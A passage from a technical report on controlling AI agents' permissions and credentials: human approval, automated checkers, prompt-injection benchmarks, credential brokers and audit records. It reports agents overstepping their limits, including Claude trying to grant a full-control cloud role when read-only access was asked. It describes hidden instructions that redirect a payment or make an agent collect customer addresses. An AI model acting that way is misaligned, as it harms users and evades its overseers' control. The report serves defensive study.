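The remaining 35 participants wrote standing rules and blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, 133 did so because a participant approved them at the time. Yan recruited part of this group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomized, but it doesn't support the idea that writing rules makes people stricter.

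### What automatic checkers miss

Claude Code now starts in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Auto mode caught 89% of clearly dangerous commands, but it does much worse when an ordinary command has the wrong target. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. A user might ask an agent to remove stale files without saying whose. The benchmark counted only the user's own files as permitted, but agents also tried to delete other people's. The permission checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions like these in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex.

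The benchmark is deliberately ambiguous, and for 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made them wrong appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A person with the same information might have approved them too. The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating the permitted owner, environment and component, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

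| Checker | Bad actions approved, original request | With the scope stated | Good actions refused, original request | With the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's starting figure is 67% here and 54% above because its checker's decisions on the same 24 actions varied between runs. The improvement is still far larger than that variation. When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, the sentences stating the scope came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions often won't be.

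Using a stronger model as the checker didn't fix the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model declined to give a verdict in the second stage of checking, which the program treats as a block. Claude Code also wrongly refused 134 of 224 legitimate actions in a separate set, up from 23. Even with the scope stated, Codex approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorized, mostly on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

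Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own tests. In March, it reported that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by employees. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who says "Clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite its history.

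Fixed rules fail in different ways. Rashidi describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, in which between 69% and 98.6% of the lists could be bypassed, depending on the kind of bypass. A shell offers many ways to write the same command, so a list of permitted actions is usually safer than a list of forbidden ones.

### Permissions written for one task

Like *Trident*, *Progent* (2025) has a language model write each task's rules before the agent reads any outside material. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes, and a mathematical solver checks whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones refused. If they wouldn't, the change takes effect automatically. Only 6% of changes widened the agent's permissions and so needed approval.

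The researchers tested *Progent* on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, chat, travel and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in what the agent reads. Attacks on an agent running GPT-4o succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with *Progent*, and the agent completed about as many tasks. On a second benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the researchers automatically approved every widening of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first rules and every widening, which meant checking a few rules rather than hundreds of actions, no AgentDojo attack succeeded.

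An attack success rate counts only what an agent tried. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also measured what a defence would have allowed. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which requires changing scheduled payment 7 to 1,200. A hidden instruction tells the agent to use the same tool to redirect payment 6 to the attacker. A rule that names only the tool has to allow both changes or neither.

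The researchers generated 10,471 test calls of this kind from the benchmark's 97 tasks. The table shows results when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the rules or made the decisions. The first row is a simple baseline.

| Method | Share of unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Attacks it would have allowed | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every tool the task needs, with any arguments | 36% | 99 of 609 | Not given |
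| *Progent* | 10% | 34 of 609 | None |
| Permission Assistant, which predicts the user's decision | 8% | 25 of 609 | Down 11 points |
| CaMeL, which tracks where data came from | 9% | 16 of 609 | Down 22 points |
| AC4A, which writes one fixed policy per task | 11% | 46 of 609 | Down 35 points |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30% | 74 of 581 | Down 3 points |

The middle four allowed similar excess, within the test's uncertainty, but differed greatly in how much work they prevented. A tight policy therefore doesn't have to make an agent less useful. Auto mode allowed about three times as much excess as *Progent*, which is unsurprising because Anthropic designed it to stop harmful actions, not to enforce least privilege.

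Newer models need these defences less. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a small test, with 20 cases per condition, in which two current models resisted every attack on banking tasks without them. Adding a strict list of permitted actions therefore stopped no further attacks, and it cut the models' completion of ordinary tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. Not every model is this resistant. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 19% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded when it had full access, and 5.8% succeeded with Codex's automatic review. The newest Claude models let through 0.09% with no checker.

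### When bad requests are rare

Suppose one request in 1,000 is bad, and a checker catches 80% of bad requests and wrongly refuses 2% of good ones. Out of 1,000 requests, it would refuse an average of 0.8 bad ones and about 20 good ones, so only about one refusal in 26 would be correct. Catching every bad request would improve this only to about one in 21. For half of its refusals to be correct while it still caught 80% of bad requests, the checker could wrongly refuse only about 0.08% of good ones.

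A checker with so many false alarms prevents one bad action for every 25 good ones it refuses, so it is still worth having if a bad action does more than 25 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Deleting a customer database would easily do that much harm. At the rates Anthropic measured in March, the threshold would be about five times. A refusal does little harm if the agent finds another way, and much more if it stops an overnight release until someone wakes up.

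The operator could instead send all 21 doubtful requests to a person, who would approve most of the good ones. But if that person also approved 46% of the bad ones, as Yan's participants did with bad requests that a model had picked out, the system would stop 0.43 bad requests per 1,000 instead of 0.8.

Having a person review every request would be even worse. At eight seconds each, 1,000 requests take more than two hours. A reviewer who noticed 13.6% of bad requests would catch one for every 16 hours of reviewing. The eight-second and 13.6% figures come from different studies, so this is only a rough estimate.

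### Why approvers fail, and what might help

Repetition is the best-documented reason people miss bad requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Many people also skip the decision altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode without permission checks.

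Approval prompts often leave out information the approver needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

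An agent's explanation of its action can also mislead the approver. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from the reviewing model so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer was less accurate when it also saw those explanations and the results of earlier tool calls. The tests were of a model, but a person who reads "removing temporary files" above a long command can be misled in the same way.

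Time pressure probably makes all of this worse. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. The evidence for this is self-reported, since none of these experiments varied the time available.

The most popular remedy, showing people fewer prompts, has limited benefit. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so people would still miss most of them without fatigue. Yan's participants who saw 10 prompts blocked no more overreach than those who saw 18.

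A broker could show the exact recipient, amount or file in place of the agent's summary. This prevents deception, but Yan's participants already saw such details and still approved 40% of the overreach. Showing the original request beside the action and pointing out any difference would probably help more. Yang and colleagues' results suggest this, at least for model-based checkers. Details about the target didn't reduce the checkers' misses overall until someone also stated which targets were allowed.

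Nobody appears to have tested a second human approver for agents' requests. If two people each caught 13.6% of bad requests independently, together they would catch 25%. They would probably tend to miss the same requests, though, and so catch fewer. Adding a person to a model helps little when the model is already much better. In Anthropic's study, the testers refused only six dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so together they would have caught 89.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

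A compulsory delay is also untested here. It could give someone time to notice a mistaken payment, but it won't help if the approver still clicks without reading when the delay ends.

### From tool calls to credentials

The error rates for tool calls don't carry over directly to credentials. An approver may see far fewer requests for credentials, which should reduce fatigue, but one mistaken approval covers every call the agent makes until the credential expires. The approver also has to decide before knowing what those calls will be.

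*Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that scopes don't limit an operation's details, such as the recipient of a transfer. The baseline in the test by Sharma and colleagues would have allowed 99 attacks because it checked only the tool, and a broker that issues an OAuth scope has much the same weakness.

Software can at least choose the narrowest scopes available. *MiniScope* (Zhu, 2025) organises permissions into a hierarchy and works out the smallest set that a task needs. It adds 1% to 6% to the agent's response time and grants fewer permissions than a language model choosing alone.

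But a task may have no single smallest set of scopes. Suppose an agent could read a user's calendar with either of two scopes, one that allows reading and changing only that user's calendar and one that allows only reading, but for everybody's calendars. Neither is narrower. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that *MiniScope* settles such choices with a cost model and doesn't discuss whether another answer could be equally good. Google's documentation leaves the choice between alternative scopes to the developer. In these cases, a person or a policy has to determine which risk to accept.

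A broker also can't rely on agents to ask for only the access they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that agents often choose a more powerful tool than the task requires. In one incident at Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to grant a role with full control of the cloud account, but auto mode blocked it.

Evidence on how people decide such requests is mostly hypothetical. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Yet 12 of the 34 people who decided every action in Yan's study let the assistant read private messages. The two groups were different, but the contrast is a reason to distrust stated intentions. Research on automatic issuance has a similar weakness. For example, Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* relies on a synthetic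 dataset.

### An experiment that could decide between them

A fair test would take place inside a company, with staff and agents doing their normal work. Researchers would randomly assign each credential request to a person, a policy written for the task, or a policy that passes doubtful cases to a person. They would also plant bad requests and intercept any approved ones before they caused harm.

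Half of the planted requests should break a written company rule. The other half should be wrong only because of something people know but no system records, such as the shop's decision yesterday to drop a supplier. The case for human approval is strongest for these unrecorded cases, which none of the studies above tested. If people caught most of them, the company would have good reason to keep human approval. If people approved them too, the company would do better to record such decisions where a policy can check them.

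Each group would need about 80 bad requests of each kind for the researchers to reliably distinguish a 60% catch rate from an 80% one. If one request in 1,000 were bad, each group would need 160,000 requests in total. Planting one in 100 would cut this to 16,000, but people who see bad requests more often may become more alert. The researchers could measure this effect by varying how often bad requests appear.

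The researchers should also count wrongful refusals and measure the time approvers spend and the delay to the agents' work. They should record what each credential allowed and what the agent used, because approving a broad credential for a harmless task is a mistake even if nothing goes wrong.

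## Whether short lifetimes help when the requester is compromised

A just-in-time system replaces a permanent credential with a permanent right to request temporary ones. The shop's release job no longer stores an AWS key, but anyone who can run code in that job can obtain a new key whenever the old one expires. In *Ephemeral Isn't Enough*, Cabra calls this the "JIT paradox" and argues that attackers don't need to find 15-minute tokens if they can take over the "factory" that makes them. Cabra works for Entro, which sells software that monitors machine identities for unusual behaviour, but the objection applies whether or not an organisation uses such software.

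The earlier formula for a stolen credential applies only if the thief can't renew it. An intruder who controls the workload can keep renewing until someone notices. Suppose the shop takes three days to notice and then refuses further renewals. With hour-long credentials renewed halfway through, the intruder has access for an average of three days and 45 minutes. With five-minute credentials, the average is three days and about four minutes. Cutting the lifetime from an hour to five minutes therefore reduces the intruder's total access by less than 1%.

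### The UNC6426 intrusion

Google Cloud describes a 2025 intrusion at a company whose GitHub build jobs obtained temporary AWS credentials through a trust policy, much as the shop's release job does. In August, attackers hid malware in Nx, a popular set of tools for JavaScript developers. When an employee opened a code editor with an Nx plugin, the plugin updated itself and ran the malware, which stole the employee's GitHub token and posted it in a public repository. Later that day, someone used the token to enter the company's GitHub account.

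Two days after the theft, a group that Google calls UNC6426 began exploring the account with a tool that extracts secrets from build systems by adding malicious jobs. The group found the credentials of a GitHub service account. On the third day it used that account to request temporary credentials for an AWS role, and AWS issued them because the trust relationship with GitHub was legitimate. The role was for deploying infrastructure, but it could also create other roles. The group used it to deploy a template whose only purpose was to create a new role with full administrator permissions.

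The attackers went from a stolen token to control of the AWS account in less than 72 hours. They then read files in S3, destroyed production servers and databases, decrypted application keys and made all the company's internal code public. The company detected them three days after the first compromise and quickly removed their access.

| Step | What could have stopped it | Why the short-lived AWS credentials didn't |
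|---|---|---|
| Malware steals the developer's token | Blocking installation scripts or running them in a sandbox | The theft happened before anyone requested AWS access |
| Intruders explore GitHub | A token limited to a few repositories, with an early expiry date | The GitHub token was a separate credential |
| A build identity obtains the AWS role | A trust policy limited to a branch that the stolen account couldn't change | The intruders could request another credential after each one expired |
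| The role creates an administrator | No permission to create roles, or a second person's approval | The intruders needed only a few minutes |
| The administrator copies and destroys data | Rules that accept requests only from approved networks and identities | The new role outlasted the credential that created it |

Google recommends all of these controls except the branch restriction, and mainly blames the role's excessive permissions. Google doesn't report that the trust policy lacked a subject condition. A branch restriction would have helped only if the stolen service account couldn't change the protected branch.

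Google also suggests letting a deployment job update existing infrastructure but not create new infrastructure. That may not be enough, because an update can add a role to an existing template. Removing the permission to create roles is more dependable.

A one-day lifetime for the developer's GitHub token might have made a large difference, because UNC6426 started work two days after the theft. The first intruders could still have left another way in. The company used short-lived credentials at the AWS end of the chain, but the GitHub token at the start still worked two days after it had appeared in public.

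A second case in the same report shows how intruders can get around a token's expiry. A group that Google links to North Korea, with moderate confidence, altered a cryptocurrency company's build system to print workload tokens in its logs. The group used a powerful token to enter a sensitive part of the Kubernetes cluster and installed a backdoor there, partly to keep its access after the token expired. It later found a fixed database password in an environment variable and used it to take over customer accounts and withdraw several million dollars.

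### How many trust policies are too broad

More companies now depend on trust policies to protect their build jobs. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) draws on data from thousands of the monitoring company's customers. It found that 54% of organisations connecting GitHub's build service to AWS relied only on temporary credentials, up from 37% in 2024. The share was 22% on Google Cloud and 5% on Azure. These figures don't measure how many trust policies are too broad, and the evidence on that comes from narrower tests.

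*No keys attached* (Datadog Security Labs, 2023) gathered the names of more than 500 AWS roles from public GitHub files and tried to obtain each role from an unrelated build job. It reports success with "a number" of them but gives no count. One role belonged to the UK's Government Digital Service. Its trust policy appeared to check both the subject and the audience, but the two checks were in separate blocks with the same name, so the configuration tool kept only the second block and silently dropped the subject check. The role could read and change every repository in an AWS account that held backup copies of the government's code. The team fixed the policy within 26 hours and found no sign of misuse.

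Others made the same mistake, including AWS. Rijal, Nipper and Emek report in *Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations* that they could obtain several roles that AWS used with its own public repositories, including one labelled "admin". AWS has since fixed those roles. According to its *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers*, AWS now refuses to save a new or edited trust policy for GitHub that doesn't check the subject. It doesn't recheck existing policies, so an old role can remain open if nobody edits its policy.

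A policy can also check the subject too loosely. This condition would probably pass AWS's test:

```json
"StringLike": {
  "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:shop/*"
}
```

It accepts a job from any branch of any repository that the shop owns. An intruder who took over a forgotten test project could obtain the role that publishes the app. A tighter condition accepts only one branch of one repository:

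```json
"StringEquals": {
  "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub":
    "repo:shop@123456/app@456789:ref:refs/heads/main"
}
```

The numbers are permanent identifiers for the owner and the repository. GitHub (2026) added them because names can be reused. If a company closes its GitHub account, a stranger can eventually register the old name, recreate the repository and receive identity tokens with the old subject. A policy that checks only the name would then accept those tokens, even if it requires an exact match.

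Skverer (2026), in *Sub:jugation*, measured how often this was possible in the cloud environments that the security company Astrix can see. Anyone could register 14% of the GitHub account names that the trust policies accepted on AWS, and 24% on Azure. On average, more than 12 cloud identities relied on each deleted name. The percentages count names, not companies or roles, and Astrix sells a product that finds trust policies like these. The stranger would also need the role's identifier, but about 13% of roughly 10,000 public build files contained one in plain text.

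GitHub's change should block most new attempts. Repositories created after 15 July 2026 automatically have the numbers in their subject, so if a stranger recreates an old repository, its subject won't match an old trust policy. Existing repositories keep the old format unless their owners opt in, so a stranger who recreated an old repository before that date could still obtain the role.

Even a perfect subject condition only identifies the job, and someone else may control what the job runs. Datadog Security Labs found that 38% of organisations had at least one GitHub build file open to script injection or dangerous triggers. In a script injection, a stranger might put a command in the title of a proposed change, and an unsafe build file would run it. If that happened in a job on the main branch with permission to request an identity token, the shop's tight condition would accept the token.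 Datadog also describes a bot that spent ten days in 2026 probing major open-source projects for such files and ran its own code in most of them.

### When the agent is genuine but its purpose has changed

An AI agent can become a compromised requester without anyone stealing a token or adding a malicious job. Suppose hidden text in a support ticket causes the shop's sales agent to collect customers' addresses. Attestation doesn't cover the agent's purpose, so it still succeeds, and the broker keeps issuing credentials however often it checks. Such agents also often have broad permissions. Tenable, a security vendor, reports that 18% of organisations have over-privileged roles that AWS's AI services can assume.

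Surapani and colleagues classify this as a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Here the agent is the deputy, and it uses the authority the manager gave it on behalf of whoever wrote the hidden text. To refuse the request, the service would have to determine whose instructions the agent was following.

Cloud providers can partly prevent an older version of this problem. Suppose the shop lets a monitoring company into its AWS account through a role. A dishonest customer of the same company could enter the shop's role name as its own, and the monitoring company would fetch the shop's data and display it to that customer. To prevent this, the monitoring company assigns each customer a different external ID and sends that customer's ID with each role request it makes for them. The shop's trust policy requires the shop's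 ID, so a request made for the dishonest customer fails. In 2024, Datadog found that 2% of the roles used by outside suppliers didn't enforce this check.

An external ID works because the monitoring company's software can identify which customer it is serving. A language model, however, processes the manager's instruction and the stranger's ticket together, and nothing reliably records which text caused the resulting action. The broker can attach the manager's name to the request, but it would attach the same name if the ticket had caused the action. Operators therefore have to limit what a misled agent can do.

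Narrow scope is the most dependable of these limits. If the sales agent can read daily totals but not customer records, no instruction in a ticket can make it export addresses with that credential. However, some investigations need those records.

The broker can limit how many credentials it grants an agent. If each credential lasts five minutes and allows the agent to read 50 customer records, an agent that keeps requesting new ones could read 600 records an hour, or 14,400 a day. A limit of four credentials per support ticket would reduce this to 200 records per ticket. But if strangers can open support tickets, an attacker could open 100 and raise the total to 20,000. The broker therefore also needs a daily limit for the agent across all tickets, although this will sometimes stop a long but legitimate investigation.

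Checks on parameters work best when a trusted system has recorded the correct value. If the agent is handling a complaint, the broker can require the customer number in each request to match the one on the ticket, which would stop a hidden instruction from making the agent read other customers' records. The check is much less useful when the manager asks why sales have fallen, since any customer's record might be relevant. It also can't verify the content of a permitted action, so an agent allowed to email only the manager could still send false figures.

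### The broker as a target

A thief who steals the broker's signing key doesn't have to compromise a workload. The thief can sign an identity document for any workload, with any expiry date. A service that checks signatures without contacting the broker will accept the forgery, and the broker will have no record of it. Services can reject documents with unusually long lifetimes, but the thief can sign a new one every five minutes. To stop the forgeries, the operator has to make every service reject the old public key. This also invalidates every legitimate workload's documents, so the operator has to replace them quickly or accept an outage.

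Brokers that store secrets are also attractive targets. In 2025 the security company Cyata disclosed nine flaws in HashiCorp Vault and five in CyberArk's competing products. The vendors had fixed them by then, but two of the Vault flaws had existed for more than eight years, according to The Hacker News (2025).

In one attack on CyberArk's software, the researchers forged the AWS reply that the software uses to confirm an AWS workload's identity. They then created a new machine identity inside the secrets manager, attached their own code to it and made the server run that code. They never supplied a password, a token or an AWS credential. In Vault, the researchers combined three flaws to impersonate another identity, gain the highest privileges and run their own code. An intruder who got that far could also delete a file that Vault needs to unlock its data, then hold the company to ransom.

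In October 2025, HashiCorp listed another Vault flaw, a way around its AWS login check. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-07* (2026) explains that Vault, in one configuration, passed its own access tokens to the plug-ins that handle logins. IBM's *Vault vulnerable to LIST authorization bypass via trailing-slash strip* describes a flaw that sometimes let a user list the names of entries in a part of the store that a rule should have hidden.

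Vault administrators can write one policy for many identities by using a placeholder for a value such as the team name, so that each team can read `secrets/{{team}}/keys`. According to stack.watch's *Auth Bypass via Identity Path Manipulation in HashiCorp Vault 2.0.4* (2026), a flaw fixed in August 2026 made Vault treat a slash in this value as part of the path. Anyone who could set the team name to `shop/payroll` could then read `secrets/shop/payroll/keys`. If a platform lets employees name their own agents, they could control a value like this without anyone realising that it affects permissions.

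The list of repaired flaws shows that operators can't assume the broker will never fail. It isn't a count of break-ins, though, and its length may partly reflect the researchers drawn to Vault by its popularity. Cyata recommends installing updates quickly and restricting which machines can reach the broker over the network. Operators also have three main ways to limit the damage if the broker fails.

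An organization can use separate issuers, for example one broker for test systems and another for production. If the two have different signing keys, someone who steals the test key can't forge production identities. But both brokers may run the same software, so one flaw could compromise both. Issuers with different names may also share signing keys. GitHub, for example, lets large customers have their own issuer address, which protects them from strangers' build jobs even when a trust policy is badly written. But Datadog Security Labs notes that GitHub signs with the same keys for every address, so a separate address wouldn't protect these customers if someone stole those keys.

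The operator can also keep the signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs documents but doesn't release the key. An intruder who controls the broker can still have the device sign documents, but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. But the intruder could sign documents with future start dates and save them. After removing an intruder, the operator should therefore replace the key, even though nobody could have copied it.

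Limits on what each issuer may grant protect against both a stolen key and a hijacked broker, as long as the broker can't change them. The shop's AWS account could let the release broker assume only the upload role, so an attacker with a forged identity would gain no other access. A company with many accounts can set such limits centrally with service control policies, AWS's organisation-wide rules. In Datadog's data, only 2.3% of organisations used these policies for the related purpose of restricting where requests may come from, up from 0.7% in 2025.

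### What expiry still achieves

Supporters of just-in-time access can accept most of these criticisms and still prefer it to permanent keys. An intruder who finds a permanent key in a build job can keep using it after losing control of the job. If the job holds keys to five services, the owner has to find and replace all five, and missing one can let the intruder return, as the Trivy team discovered. With a broker, the owner can refuse the job's next renewal in one place, and the credentials the job already holds will expire. Cabra concedes that short-lived access is better than long-lived access.

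Expiry matters more when stolen credentials spread beyond the original thief. The malware that began the UNC6426 intrusion posted the developer's token in public, where anyone could copy it. Datadog reports that a related family of malware, Shai-Hulud, also collects the short-lived credentials that cloud machines receive through a local address. Researchers found hundreds of cloud credentials in data leaked by one Shai-Hulud campaign. A stranger who found that data a week later could use the permanent keys but not the hour-long ones. But the malware could keep collecting new credentials for as long as it ran on the machine.

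Supporters also argue that frequent renewal gives the broker more chances to catch an intruder. More renewals help only if the broker checks something that may have changed, such as how many records the agent has read. A hijacked job that passes a check of its software once will usually pass it every time, so the chances aren't independent. If they were, and each renewal had a 1% chance of exposing the intruder, the broker would catch it within a day 38% of the time with 48 renewals a day, and more than 99% of the time with a renewal every two and a half minutes.

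Refusing renewal also doesn't remove anything the intruder created while the credentials worked. If UNC6426's victim had only cut off the build job, the new administrator role would have remained. Google Cloud recommends an immediate alert whenever a build job creates a powerful role. Such an alert could have exposed the intruders before they began destroying servers. After cutting off a compromised job, its owner still needs to search for new roles, keys, scheduled jobs and backdoors before treating the intrusion as over.

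## What records of issuance and revocation can prove

After a compromised job is cut off, its owner has to find out what it did while its credentials worked. The broker's records list the credentials the job received, and the records of the storage service and the database list what the job did with them. If the broker issued a key at 10:00 and the storage service accepted an upload at 10:02, an investigator still has to show that the upload used that key and that nobody has altered either record since.

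### What to record about a grant

Suppose the shop's release agent asks the broker for a key to upload version 2.4.1 of the app. A useful record of the grant might be:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T10:00:02Z",
  "request": "req-7f3a",
  "task": "publish app 2.4.1",
  "agent": "spiffe://shop.example/release-agent",
  "onBehalfOf": "release-manager@shop.example",
  "evidence": {
    "buildJob": "ci-58121",
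    "subject": "repo:shop/app:branch:main",
    "testsPassed": true
  },
  "policy": "release-upload, version 12",
  "decision": "allow",
  "approver": "none (decided by policy)",
  "credential": "ASIAEXAMPLE7F3A",
  "scope": "s3:PutObject on shop-releases/app/2.4.1/app.zip",
  "expires": "2026-12-01T10:15:02Z"
}
```

If the issuance entry records the evidence and the policy version used for a decision, an investigator can repeat that decision months later, even if the administrator has since changed the rule. The approver field needs a value even when no person was involved, because a blank could also mean that the broker failed to record the approver. The entry is written before the agent uses the key, so later entries have to record how the key was used and when access ended, and they must repeat the request number or the key's identifier to link back to the first entry.

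In their draft on agent identity, Kasselman and colleagues require audit events to record at least:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the person or system it is acting for, if any
- the resource or tool
- the requested action and the decision
- the time, and an identifier that links related events
- any assessment of the agent's condition or risk that influenced the decision
- any revocation or other remedy, and its cause

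This minimum leaves out the policy version, the approver, and the credential's identifier, scope and expiry. The draft asks for versioned policies in another section and recommends logging token identifiers or hashes. But an operator could record all seven items and still be unable to establish which version of a rule allowed an upload or how long the key lasted.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* has similar gaps. When the broker refuses a request, it signs a record of the failed check and the reason. When it attempts a change, it signs a record of the start and end times, the result and, where available, a fingerprint of the system's state afterwards. The database tables for these two kinds of record have no column for the agent's identity or the policy version. Those details are in the original request and certificate, so the operator has to keep those documents too.

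### An upload with a revocation halfway through

Suppose the file is large and the agent uploads it in eight parts. The monitoring system then discovers that someone changed the build file after its review, and the engineer on call revokes the key. Together, the systems would hold these records:

| Time | Recorded by | Event | Link to the other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:02 | Broker | Key issued | Request, build job and key |
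| 10:02:10 | Storage service | Part 1 accepted | Key |
| 10:03:40 | Monitoring system | Unreviewed change found | Build job |
| 10:04:00 | Broker | Engineer orders revocation, citing the unreviewed change | Request and key |
| 10:04:03 | Storage service | Part 5 accepted | Key |
| 10:04:05 | Storage service | Part 6 refused | Key |
| 10:15:02 | Nobody | Key expires | None |

S3 doesn't create the finished file until the program sends a final request to join the parts, so customers never receive this version. The five accepted parts stay in storage until someone deletes them, and these records show which parts to delete.

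The sequence of events depends on the clocks of three systems. Part 5 appears to have arrived three seconds after the revocation, but if the broker's clock was four seconds slow, the engineer ordered the revocation after the part had arrived.

### Matching a grant to its use

AWS's CloudTrail service, which records calls to a customer's account, is a good example of how to match records from two systems. When the broker obtains the key, CloudTrail logs an `AssumeRole` event that includes the new key's identifier but not its secret part. A shortened entry for the first part of the upload would be:

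```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-12-01T10:02:10Z",
  "eventSource": "s3.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "UploadPart",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/release-upload/req-7f3a",
    "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLE7F3A",
    "sessionContext": {
      "sourceIdentity": "release-manager@shop.example"
    }
  },
  "requestParameters": {
    "bucketName": "shop-releases",
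    "key": "app/2.4.1/app.zip"
  }
}
```

The investigator can look up the key's identifier in the `AssumeRole` event to find when AWS issued the key and to whom. The last part of the `arn` is a session name, which the broker chose to match its own request number. The investigator can use that number to find the broker's record and, through it, the build job and the policy. If every release job used the same session name, the investigator would have to rely on the key's identifier alone. *Sovereign Execution Broker* labels each AWS session with the approval certificate's identifier and one-time number.

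CloudTrail doesn't log uploads to S3 unless the customer turns on data events, which cost extra. Without them, the shop could prove that the agent received a key but not how the agent used it.

Matching is harder when a service accepts only one fixed API key, as the shop's supplier does, because the supplier's log shows the same key for every agent. The shop's gateway can add a request number to each call, but the supplier may not record it. The investigator would then have to match the gateway's log to the supplier's by time and content, which fails if two agents ask for the same delivery notices in the same second.

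Short lifetimes also multiply the records. If 10,000 workloads renew five-minute credentials halfway through, the broker issues 5.76 million a day. At a kilobyte each, the records take up less than six gigabytes a day, which is cheap to store. Interpreting them is harder, because each credential appears in the logs for only a few minutes. Monitoring software can't compare a key's behaviour with last week's, and a network address that belonged to one container at 10:02 may belong to another by 10:20.

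Records of issuance and revocation need an identifier that outlasts the credential. Kasselman and colleagues expect an agent's identifier to stay the same for as long as the workload's identity exists. If a platform starts a new agent for each task, that identity may last only a few minutes, so the record should also name the agent's owner and the template it came from. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask whether details attached to an agent's identity should be temporary or fixed.

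### Where the person's name gets lost

Agents can make many authenticated calls that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. Surapani and colleagues call this the attribution gap. They cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments, and infer that about three-quarters of deployments lack this accountability if the sample is representative. This estimate probably overstates the problem, because an organisation that could trace actions in most of its systems would still count among the other 72%.

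Tokens can carry the necessary names. In the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, an access token holds the agent's identifier in its `client_id` claim and the person's in `sub`. Token exchange can add nested `act` claims for the agents in between. But the service has to log these claims as well as check them. If it logs only `sub`, the release manager will appear to have uploaded the file personally.

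AWS keys have no actor claims, but the broker can attach a source identity, which is the manager's address in the example above. AWS logs it with the session's later calls and keeps it if the session takes on another role. Nobody can change it during the session. The broker can also attach session tags, such as a ticket number, but these normally appear only in the record of the key's issue, and they pass to another role only if the broker marks them to. AWS doesn't check whether the manager asked for the upload, so both labels are only as reliable as the broker.

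When one program queues work for another, the name of the person who requested it is often lost. For example, a manager's request may wait in a queue until a purchasing program reads it overnight and connects to the supplier under its own identity. The order can be traced to the manager only if the queued message included the manager's name and the program recorded it.

If a person gives an agent their own password, the log attributes everything the agent does to that person and doesn't identify the agent. NIST's *Back to the Future* (August 2026) warns that sharing credentials creates accountability gaps. It also objects to running agents under a user's local account, because this undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that people can't credibly deny what they authorized. In comments to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a broader gap between the fine-grained results people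 expect from identity systems and what organisations have implemented.

Even a complete chain of signatures doesn't establish what a person wanted. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that someone's key signed a delegation from proof that the person intended a particular result. If the release manager signs "publish version 2.4.1" and the agent uploads the wrong file, the signature proves only the delegation. They argue that more cryptography can't close this gap. To show intent, the manager would have to approve the exact upload, or someone would have to prove that the upload necessarily fell within the instruction. An approval is also poor evidence of intent if the manager clicks without reading, and NIST makes the same point about frequent prompts.

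### When access really ended

Expiry usually produces no log entry, because nothing has to happen when a key reaches its end date. This hardly matters for the release agent's key, because the issuance record gives the expiry time and AWS refuses the key afterwards. It matters more for Vault's temporary database accounts, which keep working until Vault deletes them. Vault's audit log covers requests, not automatic deletions, so evidence of the deletion is normally in the server's operating log. An operator who keeps only the audit log may be unable to show that the account was deleted.

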